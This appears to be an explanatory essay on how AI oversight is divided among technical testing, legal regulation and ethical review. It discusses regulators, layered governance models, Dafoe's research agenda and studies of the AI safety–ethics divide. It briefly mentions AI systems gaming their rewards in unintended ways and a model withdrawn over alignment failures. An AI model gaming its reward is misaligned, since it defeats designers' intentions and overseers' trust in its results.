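# Fragmentation of AI Governance Across Technical, Legal and Ethical Domains

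## The technical, legal and ethical oversight of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. A large part of it is oversight, the checking of particular systems, which falls into three domains. In the technical domain, engineers measure what a system can do and how it fails. In the legal domain, regulators and judges decide whether it complies with the law. In the ethical domain, ethicists and review boards ask whether anyone ought to build it, or use it in the way proposed. All of these groups may review a program that ranks job applicants, usually at different times and with different documents.

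An oversight function is any person, team or body whose job is to check an AI system, such as a company's test team, a regulator, an auditor or an ethics board. Its remit is whatever it has the authority and duty to examine. Remits rarely cover every risk exactly once. A risk in no function's remit is a gap, and a risk in two or more remits is an overlap. Scholars of international institutions study large-scale overlap as "regime complexity", which *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on global AI governance, explains as the interaction of several governance mechanisms with overlapping mandates. Overlap can help, since a second check may catch what an earlier one missed, but it can also leave a company with contradictory orders.

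Fragmentation is the division of oversight among functions that do not share information, concepts or decisions. Dividing the work among specialists is harmless in itself, but problems arise when a judge cannot get or interpret the results of software tests, or when the testers never learn what the judge ruled.

### Who checks AI systems

Technical oversight begins inside the companies. In September 2026, executives of six large developers and chip makers signed an accord with the White House on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls to monitor its models in training and use, an internal team to check whether those controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports.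 The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026.

Governments test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its more than 100 technical staff examine leading models before and after release. Developers supply the models under voluntary agreements, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that no law lets the institute demand them. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026)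 reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which helps evaluators measure the models' underlying capabilities.

The European Union has the most elaborate legal oversight of AI, under its AI Act of 2024, which Marcelin (2026) describes in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. Each member state must name a notifying authority, which leaves assessment to independent organisations that it designates, known as notified bodies. These carry out conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells it. Once a high-risk system is on the market, a market surveillance authority takes over and can request documents, evaluate the system and impose fines. The European Commission's AI Office is the only enforcer for general-purpose models.

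Much of this oversight is new or has yet to begin. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that an amending law had already postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems by then.

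Courts usually become involved last, after someone alleges a breach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats one pending case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, as a test of whether laws written for human conduct can deal with breaches by models and agents that a company operates.

Ethical oversight has no comparable system. Its most established institution is the research ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, which approves or rejects studies before they start. As *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) explains, the board's authority covers only risks to study participants, not harm to outsiders or how others later use the findings. Some companies have their own ethics boards. According to *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025), these usually include ethicists, lawyers, social scientists, data scientists and business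 leaders, who review projects, recommend changes and look into complaints.

Academic conferences add another check by letting reviewers flag ethical concerns in AI papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), which followed papers across resubmissions, found that often only one reviewer on a panel raises the concern. If the conference rejects the paper and the researchers send it elsewhere, the new reviewers may never hear of the problem, because the first panel has no way to pass it on. Oversight can therefore fragment on a small scale within one domain, even when reviewers do not disagree about ethics.

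These bodies have unequal powers and expertise. The British institute has the testers but relies on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the AI Office can demand documentation, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. A company ethics board mostly reviews and makes recommendations.

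### Fragmentation between disciplines, institutions and countries

People use "fragmentation" for at least three different situations, and the remedies differ.

Fragmentation between disciplines can occur inside a single office. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) reports on workshops whose participants complained that legal and compliance staff often lead data governance without enough technical or operational input. They said the resulting frameworks are hard to implement and audit. These are practitioners' impressions rather than measurements, but they are plausible, since a lawyer could write a rule about data that the engineers' systems cannot track.

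The United States offers an example of fragmentation between institutions in one country. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, and its head was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Yet the evaluations appear to have had little influence on the outcome, which emerged from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which formally took the decision, so organisational distance is unlikely to explain this. Nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources, and it is hard for outsiders to check how such a decision was made.

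Fragmentation between countries was also evident in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

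Fragmentation across the technical, legal and ethical domains occurs between disciplines, and between institutions within one country or one legal order such as the EU. Most writing on "fragmented AI governance" covers differences between national rules, which only occasionally bear on the division between domains. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of policy texts from the United States, the EU and China, concludes that governments fail to coordinate partly because they are governing different objects. European texts treat AI as a product that must pass an assessment, while American texts treat it as an engineering system that must perform robustly. This explanation also applies within a country, where an engineer and a lawyer in the same organisation can understand AI just as differently.

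### Gasser and Almeida's layered model

In *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017), the legal scholar Urs Gasser and the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida gave an early and influential account of how the domains might fit together. They cited Oxford researchers who feared that separate rules for algorithms, AI and robotics would lead people to treat legal and ethical problems as unrelated. They proposed a stack of three layers between society and AI applications.

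The technical layer is at the bottom and consists of the algorithms and data engineers use to build a system. Gasser and Almeida place here both principles for accountable algorithms (responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness) and rules for collecting and managing data, including safeguards against discrimination.

In Gasser and Almeida's model, the ethical layer sits above the technical layer and covers general concerns that apply to every kind of AI system. Sources for these concerns include human rights and the principles of professional bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE. Their example is an insurer whose software charges some people higher premiums because of their gender or age, which would violate the principle of equal treatment.

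The top layer is the social and legal one, where societies create institutions and allocate responsibility. For example, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed a public body that would define AI, run a certification process, and exempt some research settings from strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Gasser and Almeida expected technical standards and principles to develop in the near term and legislation to follow later.

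The design comes from computer networking. In the late 1970s, engineers drew up the Open Systems Interconnection model, which splits communication between computers into seven layers with separate functions. Such layering is a form of modularity, and Gasser and Almeida drew on Yoo's 2013 law review article, *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy*, for the theory of modularity.

Yoo explains that when the tasks in a system all affect one another, anyone who changes one task has to work out how the change affects all the rest. A modular design reduces the number of interdependencies that anyone must analyse. The designer groups tasks that depend heavily on each other inside one module and draws the boundaries where dependence is weak. For example, twelve tasks that can all affect one another make 66 pairs to examine. Sorting them into three modules of four, with a single interface between any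 two modules, leaves 21 connections, 18 inside the modules and 3 between them.

The interface carries only the information that the designer expects other modules to need and hides the rest, which engineers call information hiding. In Yoo's example, a computer must send data to a printer in the right format, but whether the printer uses a laser or ink makes no difference to the computer. The printer's maker can therefore redesign the insides without telling anyone.

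If the technical, ethical and legal questions about an AI system were mostly separate, oversight would be easier, because engineers could test the system without legal training and regulators could rely on a short certificate. But this benefit depends on drawing the boundaries where the questions depend little on each other, and Yoo adds that designers can rarely know in advance where that is. The boundaries between engineering, ethics and law predate AI and reflect how the professions are trained. Gasser and Almeida offer no analysis showing that these boundaries also separate questions that depend little on each other in AI governance.

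Their own insurance example suggests otherwise. Suppose an ethics board objects to premiums that vary with gender, and the engineers respond by deleting gender from the data. Occupation or type of car may still act as a proxy for gender, so the premiums barely change. Comparing men's premiums with women's would reveal this, but the test needs the deleted data, and the company's lawyers have advised against keeping personal information that the software no longer uses. Each group acted sensibly on the information it had, but the unfair pricing continues because the information needed to expose it did not pass between them. *Modularity Theory and Internet Regulation* (Yoo, 2016) describes the general problem that people inside each module optimise for local conditions, which can make the system as a whole worse.

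AI systems are often hard to separate into parts. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares the mixture of datasets and models behind a finished system to a blended soup. Different combinations can produce the same behaviour, so an inspector cannot trace a behaviour to the component responsible. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) lists this among the obstacles to auditing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that some risks arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, and cannot be seen until the system is in use. Yet *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises interviews in which Widder and Nafus found that engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. This evidence concerns the makers of AI rather than its overseers, but it is a fairly short inference that oversight functions that each inspect one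 aspect of a system will have trouble detecting effects that arise from several aspects together.

Gasser and Almeida called their layers "interacting" but said little about how they interact. The closest they came was to say that the technical foundations support the layers above them, and that principles from the technical and ethical layers can be a starting point for legal norms. Both remarks describe upward influence. Gasser and Almeida did not discuss what should happen when a new law changes what engineers have to test, who must pass which findings to whom, or whose view prevails in a conflict. A five-page article that presents its model as a "helpful heuristic" can't fairly be expected to cover all of this. But a networking standard would be most exact on these points, because a layered network works only if the engineers on both sides of a boundary know what will cross it.

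Higher layers of governance also influence lower ones. In *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, Sabbah and Uziel (2026) note that a rule about fair outcomes may force developers to change their training data. Their later model drops the ethical layer. Law can also change the vocabulary of governance. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) compared documents from before and after agreement on the EU's AI Act and found that technical concepts had displaced talk of self-regulation and ethical principles. The new vocabulary had not yet closed the gap between high-level values and their practical application.

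The threefold division soon became a common way to organise the field. In 2018, a Royal Society journal published a theme issue on the "ethical, legal and technical" challenges of governing AI. In its introduction, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Cath calls law, ethics and technology the three "guiding forces" of AI governance and says that they can complement one another. Cath also reports weaknesses that the contributors found in each. Some legal proposals were too narrow in scope, some ethical ones were vague and had no means of enforcement, and some technical approaches risked narrowing a complicated social idea such as fairness "beyond recognition". Cath describes the debate over when to use which approach, or which combination, as unresolved.

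## Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and the separation of research communities

The theme issue that Cath introduced divided AI governance by profession, while *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), published the same year, divided it by the kind of question researchers ask. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote this research agenda at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to orient newcomers to the field. It is more a list of questions than an argument, and Dafoe warns in the preface that its 53 pages are neither comprehensive nor authoritative.

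The agenda focuses on four extreme risks from "advanced AI", meaning systems far more capable than those of 2018. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow. AI could set off a war between great powers. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values. Competition could slowly force everyone to give up things they value to keep up with their rivals. Dafoe treats these risks as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and concludes that good institutions are nearly necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. This focus reflects the intended readers, who already gave priority to extreme stakes. Dafoe says it does not imply that such dangers are likely or that they matter most. The agenda gives little space to ordinary harms, such as a hiring program that discriminates.

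### Three research clusters

Dafoe distinguishes AI safety, which deals with how people build AI, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. He adds in a footnote that the two can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work of making AI beneficial. Law and ethics therefore both fall under governance, along with economics, diplomacy and military strategy, whereas Gasser and Almeida put them in separate layers.

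Dafoe divides governance research into three clusters and explains them by comparison with building a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how much effort it will take to make them safe. Research on AI politics is like studying the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may harm one another in pursuing them. Research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan, looking for the infrastructure, laws and norms that would make the best city if everyone could cooperate.

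Dafoe expects conversation to be denser within a cluster than between clusters, but adds that "most work in this space will need to engage with the other clusters". One example from the agenda is the "safety production function", the relationship between what developers put into safety (money, talent, computing power, time for evaluation) and how safe the system turns out. If developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for 1 to 10 percent of the cost of building a system, and a small lead in performance isn't worth a great deal, existing institutions might cope. If safety costs more than the system itself, and a small lead brings great wealth or power, governments may need far more drastic institutions. Someone designing a regulator would first need engineers to estimate this relationship.

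Dafoe also asks, in a single sentence, whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. Non-experts could then judge the objectives politically, and inspectors could verify them while learning fewer technical secrets. In Yoo's terms, this would be an interface between the two groups.

### Conditions for cooperation among states

The most developed account of cooperation in the agenda concerns an international race to build advanced AI. Dafoe conjectures that countries are more likely to reach an agreement when:

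1. they all see a strong interest in having one;
2. they trust each other in other matters;
3. they broadly agree on what it should contain, including what would count as compliance;
4. compliance is easy to verify, quickly and in public;
5. a country that keeps the agreement risks little if another breaks it, for example because the cheat would need a long time to gain an advantage;
6. they have few other incentives to break it.

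Dafoe thought AI was a harder case than other subjects of international agreement on the last four conditions. He thought it might do better on the first if governments came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human existence, and on the second because relations between China and the West were cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races. This view of relations was out of date by 2022, when *AI Governance*, his chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, described how the two sides were separating their supply chains, commerce and research.

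The agenda also sketches four models of a third-party institution that could help to prevent or end a race. The most modest is an international agency that sets and administers safety standards. Dafoe thought this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, since countries need common knowledge of what counts as compliance. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also verify compliance, rule on breaches and authorise states to impose sanctions. A stronger institution could enforce the rules itself. The most ambitious model is named after the Atomic Development Authority, a proposed agency that would have directly controlled dangerous nuclear materials. The AI equivalent would be a global development programme with a monopoly on the technology, largely outside the control of the great powers, though people disagree about whether any central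 institution should have such authority.

Only a little of this applies to oversight within one country. A test team and a regulator also have to agree on what counts as compliance, and one of them needs a way to verify it. Most of the other conditions concern rivals who might cheat, but an ethics board and a market surveillance authority have little to gain by cheating each other. If they fail to cooperate, it is more likely because neither has a duty to, or because neither can use the other's documents, and Dafoe's conditions don't help with either problem.

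### How little the agenda covers coordination between domains

In the agenda, "coordination" mainly means cooperation among states and firms that might otherwise race each other. Dafoe also uses the word for citizens who organise politically with the help of AI. The agenda contains no theory of why technical, legal and ethical oversight become separated, or of what happens when they do, so citing it as an account of such silos misreads it.

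Dafoe mentions law only in passing. He refers to customary international law and "soft law" agreements, to the legal tools a state might use to take control of AI companies, and to the rule of law as a protection against tyranny. A short section titled "Public Opinion and Regulation" is nearly all about public opinion, and his main worry about regulation there is that an alarmed public might demand too much of it. His lists of the experts needed for different parts of the agenda include computer scientists, economists, neuroscientists, political scientists, and scholars of ethics, psychology and religion, but no legal scholars.

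The ideal governance cluster would have to combine values, laws and institutions, and Dafoe calls it the least developed cluster, both in the agenda and among researchers generally. It takes up four pages, compared with nineteen for the technical landscape and fourteen for politics. Dafoe comes close to the problem of fragmentation in one line, which lists who may make which decisions and "what information is transmitted to whom" among the matters that institutional designers must settle. Gasser and Almeida had left the same question open a year earlier. Dafoe asks it about global institutions and doesn't try to answer it.

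None of this is a failing in a document meant to introduce researchers to a set of problems, but it leaves the remark about engaging with other clusters as a hope, with no mechanism for achieving it.

### Institutional fit

The 2022 chapter is more useful on oversight because Dafoe gives a method for judging whether an institution suits a problem. An analyst first identifies the externalities, including who suffers harm that the people responsible don't bear and how far it spreads. The analyst then asks whether an existing or proposed institution has a remit covering the right territory and issues, legitimate representation of the people affected, technical and institutional competence, and enough influence to change behaviour.

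Dafoe uses self-driving cars as an example. Traffic safety agencies already oversee cars driven by humans, so they seem the natural regulators, but they would need new ways to evaluate safety, such as simulators and crash statistics from whole fleets. Courts would have to work out how to divide liability between manufacturers and users. Insurers might set different prices depending on whether the human or the software was driving. Hackers might take over an entire fleet at once, a risk on a scale that human drivers never posed. Dafoe argues that the more an issue differs from what a competent and legitimate institution already does, the harder it will be to adapt that institution or build another.

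The example draws on technical and legal work throughout. Ethics appears only as the trolley problem, the puzzle of whom a car should hit when it can't avoid hitting someone, which Dafoe considers "largely irrelevant" to improving human well-being. He is probably right about that, but an ethicist might reply that the example leaves out better questions, such as whether it is fair to test unproven cars on roads where pedestrians never agreed to take part.

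By this checklist, Britain's AI Security Institute and most company ethics boards lack influence. The method is limited, though, because it judges one institution at a time against one problem. Three bodies might together have every property on the list and still fail if the one with the competence never reports to the one with the influence.

According to Dafoe, adaptation is hardest where society disagrees about the goal. His example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such system wrongly marked black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. Researchers then showed that when true reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect predictor must treat the groups unequally by at least one common statistical measure. Improving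 the software can't settle which measure to use. Dafoe says the problem is difficult because the political community has not agreed on principles for such decisions, so institutions have no settled standard to apply.

Dafoe also notes in the chapter that AI researchers do almost all the work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Social scientists have long studied a similar problem, because companies, armies and bureaucracies also pursue goals that the people meant to control them never set. Remedies for that problem include whistleblower protection, transparency and oversight, and Dafoe thinks alignment research would benefit from social scientists' help.

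### The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics

The best evidence on whether researchers engage across fields comes from a dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, two communities that both want to prevent harm from AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on superintelligence. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those worries into engineering tasks, such as preventing a system from earning its reward in ways its designers never intended. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies. Its researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, and organise much of their work around fairness, accountability and transparency.

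When an AI system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers tend to look at the society that produced the data and decided where to use the system. Suppose a diagnostic program trained on patients at a wealthy hospital performs worse at a poorer one. A safety researcher may see the errors as a failure of robustness, because the new data differ from the training data, while an ethics researcher may see the same errors as discrimination.

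Critics on each side have an argument against the other. One, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that concern with unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them in marginalised groups. The engineering side's complaint, which they call the "scoping argument", is that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

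Each argument has some force, but neither shows that the work conflicts. The distraction argument is strongest when a single budget must fund both kinds of research. It is weaker when one piece of work serves both, which Dafoe believes happens often. In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe calls framing the two as opponents "unlikely to be helpful" and often misplaced, and recommends "scalable governance", meaning solutions to present problems that will still be useful against extreme ones. Auditing rules might be an example. The vagueness raised in the scoping argument is a reason for engineers and ethicists to specify requirements together rather than work apart.

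### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tested how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics communities are by looking at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety and papers that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics. The two groups were almost equal in size, and just 9.5 percent of papers matched both kinds of keyword. They then mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

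They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one field, far more than chance would produce according to their statistical tests. With two groups of similar size, chance would give about half.

Part of the figure follows from the method, however. Roytburg and Miller label authors by their papers, and co-authors share a paper. Someone who has published only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has published only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to count as both. Collaborations between the two sides must therefore involve authors with mixed records, who make up 51 percent of the network, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain in their main text how they assigned these people to a side. Their significance tests don't solve this problem. One test shuffles the authors' labels at random, which breaks the connection between papers and labels,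 so even a fairly integrated field would look segregated by comparison.

A second network, which links papers that share an author, avoids this problem because a paper's label doesn't depend on its neighbours. In that network, 71.2 percent of links were still within one field, which is probably the fairer measure of the divide.

Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship links between researchers. Two authors who have written a paper together are one hop apart, and two who only share a co-author are two hops apart. Within five hops, 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5 percent in networks with the same structure but shuffled labels. These connections are thus about a fifth less common than chance would predict. The difference is statistically solid but not especially large, since nearly four in five pairs would be unconnected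 within five hops even with shuffled labels.

Their most dramatic claim is that the connection between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure is still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. For the top 5 percent of authors, the figures are 88.1 percent with the real labels and 86.4 percent with shuffled ones. Much of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody, and has nothing to do with safety and ethics.

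The claim that these links are unusually fragile has the same problem. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity collapses much faster than in their null models when they remove the most connected authors, but their table contradicts this for the shuffled networks. After they removed 200 authors, the top 5 percent's share of paths fell by 37 percentage points in the real network and by 39 in the shuffled ones. In the abstract, they also mistakenly attribute more than 85 percent of the bridging connections to 5 percent of papers, although the table gives that figure for authors.

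Several measures still show a moderate separation. It concerns who works with whom, and researchers may read each other's work without writing together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this and conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They therefore want conferences to run joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together and that use mixed review panels. They also propose shared benchmarks, such as one in which a model must both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat groups fairly.

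### Whether papers discuss the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 3,555 papers, split almost equally between AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics half includes everything published at the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety researchers have no comparable conference and often publish outside peer review, so the other half combines an existing collection with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, so their sample missed some of this safety work.

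Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes of engagement. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other side. Disengagement means that they ignore it. Under compartmentalised coexistence they put the other field's concerns beside their own without examining how the two interact. Critical bridging involves mapping the disagreements openly and looking for problems that both can work on. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discussed the other field and on how far it combined the concerns of both. Two high or low scores place a paper in one of the four modes:

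| | Keeps the fields' concerns apart | Combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the other field little or not at all | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| Discusses the other field in substance | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the papers that the model could process in full. Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention AI safety, and 60 percent of the safety papers never mention AI ethics. Among papers that do refer to the other field, 5.5 percent of ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 0.9 percent of safety papers.

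The scoring deserves some caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by scoring 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had not initially classed as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was initially mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when persuaded, so the final figures don't measure agreement between independent raters. They also checked only 100 of the papers the model had classed as disengaged, so they may have missed some bridging papers.

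The word "disengagement" is a more basic problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score shows only that a paper doesn't discuss them. A paper on detecting outliers in sensor data may have no reason to. The 95.4 percent figure is good evidence that the tensions go undiscussed, but much weaker evidence of hostility or neglect.

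The few papers that do engage are more likely to discuss what AI should value, and they rarely deal with engineering. About 30 percent of the bridging and confrontation papers deal with normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper applies a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a model should learn. None of the 91 bridging and confrontation papers works on making systems robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

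Separation between research communities matters because safeguards can interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language in a model can bias it against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that it is harder to build a learning system that is both robust and private than one that is only robust or only private. A team that tests for only one property can report success without noticing its effect on the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of such interactions, including who is harmed.

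Even so, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for shared work on shared problems. They leave open whether bringing the communities and their philosophies together is feasible, or even desirable. Separate communities can follow independent lines of inquiry, and a forced synthesis might dilute both. Researchers who ignore the quarrel can concentrate on concrete technical goals. Coexistence can hold together a coalition that presents a united front to regulators, and open confrontation sometimes reveals whose evidence counts and who decided that it should. The drawbacks are that people reinvent what others already know, and that problems lying between the fields go unstudied.

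The case for keeping research communities separate is sound for discovery but weaker for oversight decisions. Two research groups can disagree for years with little harm, and may learn something from it. A regulator must allow or refuse a product by a certain date, and needs whatever both groups know before then.

Neither study measures how separate these researchers are from lawyers and regulators. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers into safety, ethics and mixed, and took some of their ethics keywords from writing on regulation, so a paper on legal liability would probably have counted as ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers in both fields raise concerns about weak governance. Ethics papers treat governance mainly as a way to assign liability, and safety papers treat it as a way to keep systems reliable. This shows how computing researchers write about law, but not whether lawyers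 and regulators read their work. The gap between those groups could be wider or narrower than the one between safety and ethics.

### Agreement on policy without agreement on theory

Even if the two communities don't settle their differences soon, they might still support the same policies. Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, proposed this for a closely related split, between researchers who emphasise the near-term effects of AI and those who emphasise the long term. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people set aside their disagreement about principles and agree on a particular measure, each for their own reasons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent.

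Both groups could support rules against AI-generated disinformation without agreeing on the best reason for them. One group may support them because false stories damage elections now, and the other because a society that can't tell truth from falsehood will handle more powerful AI badly. Norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse offer a similar opportunity to cooperate.

Maas and Stix used the history of other technologies to argue that unity helps. In the 1970s, biologists worried about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, and met with lawyers at Asilomar in California to agree on shared safety standards. In 2003, nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public argument that left behind a caricature of their field. These cases are suggestive, but a few chosen examples can't establish that unity caused the different outcomes.

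The later data give the proposal some support. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model code the 163 papers outside disengagement, it recorded 1,254 instances of a paper taking up a particular risk or remedy. The papers endorsed the point in 71 percent of these, accepted it with conditions in another 26 percent, and contested it in just over 1 percent. Nobody checked this coding against independent human judgement, and the sample consists of the few papers that engage at all. Still, the result fits the view that the communities differ more over priorities and philosophy than over particular measures.

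Maas and Stix acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. Because the parties never examined their reasons, none of them knows in advance which new case will break the agreement. A quick deal may also cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and commits nobody to anything. They recommend tying each agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme that names the safety tests a product must pass.

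## What each kind of oversight examines and what it misses

A buyer can learn from a safety certificate how a product behaved in the tests it passed, but not whether the maker owes anyone compensation or whether anybody should use the product for a given job. Lawyers and ethicists deal with those questions using different evidence.

At a bail hearing soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or keep the person in jail. Some courts use software to produce a risk score, which estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a later hearing. An engineer can check past scores against which defendants turned up. A defence lawyer can argue that the court gave the defendant no real opportunity to contest the score. An ethicist can object to jailing anyone on a statistical prediction, however accurate. Any one of them could be satisfied while the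 other two had good reason to stop the court from using the scores.

### What the three domains examine

Technical testers measure how a model behaves under conditions they set. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) describes testers choosing a target such as bias, defining a measure for it (for example, how strongly a model links occupations with one gender), taking the measurement and judging the result. Their evidence includes scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), ratings by human annotators and records of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. They do much of this work around the time of release and usually produce a score or a report. Test results alone do not oblige anyone to act. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that OpenAI pulled its next model in September 2026 over alignment failures, but that was the company's own decision.

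*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation* separates three layers at which a harm can show up. Suppose a model might give out dangerous biological information. At the capability layer, testers check whether the model can produce it. At the human interaction layer, researchers study people using the model, perhaps to see whether a laboratory worker might follow its instructions and assemble a dangerous compound by accident. At the systemic layer, analysts model how a new biological hazard might spread. A benchmark covers only the capability layer. Studying the human interaction layer requires participants, and studying the systemic layer requires pilot releases, forecasts, or research on institutions that have adopted the system.

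Regulators and judges examine whether a person, company or public body met its legal duties. They rely mostly on documents, testimony and expert reports. A model has no legal duties, so someone has to connect its behaviour to a party that does. United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* observes that law typically applies after harm has happened. Exceptions include the checks that the EU's AI Act requires before sale. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

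Legal oversight has the strongest powers, as it can lead to orders, fines, compensation and occasionally prison. An Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight in high-risk systems. Florida is seeking restrictions on OpenAI's future model development as part of a child-safety lawsuit, a demand that TLT calls unprecedented. But officials can do little about a harm that breaks no rule or that they can't trace to a defendant.

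Ethical reviewers judge whether a project's aims and likely effects are acceptable, including who benefits and who bears the risk. They rely on study plans, argument and sometimes accounts from people the system will affect. Outside research ethics boards, few of them can stop a project. United Nations University notes that many ethical frameworks list risks and principles without specifying who is accountable for harm. A developer can therefore endorse one without changing its practices.

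Reviewers who see only a plan don't know how the finished system will behave. They also may not hear from the right people, and they can hardly weigh harms that nobody has told them about. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* criticizes 30-day consultations in which civil society groups volunteer their expertise while companies send full-time policy teams with lobbying budgets. This is an advocate's complaint rather than a measurement.

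| | Technical testing | Legal oversight | Ethical review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | How a model behaves under set conditions | Whether a person, company or public body met its duties | Whether aims and likely effects are acceptable |
| Accepts as evidence | Benchmark scores, human ratings, attempted attacks | Documents, testimony, expert reports | Study plans, argument, accounts from people affected |
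| Usually acts | Around the time of release | After harm or a complaint; before sale for some products | Before a study or project starts |
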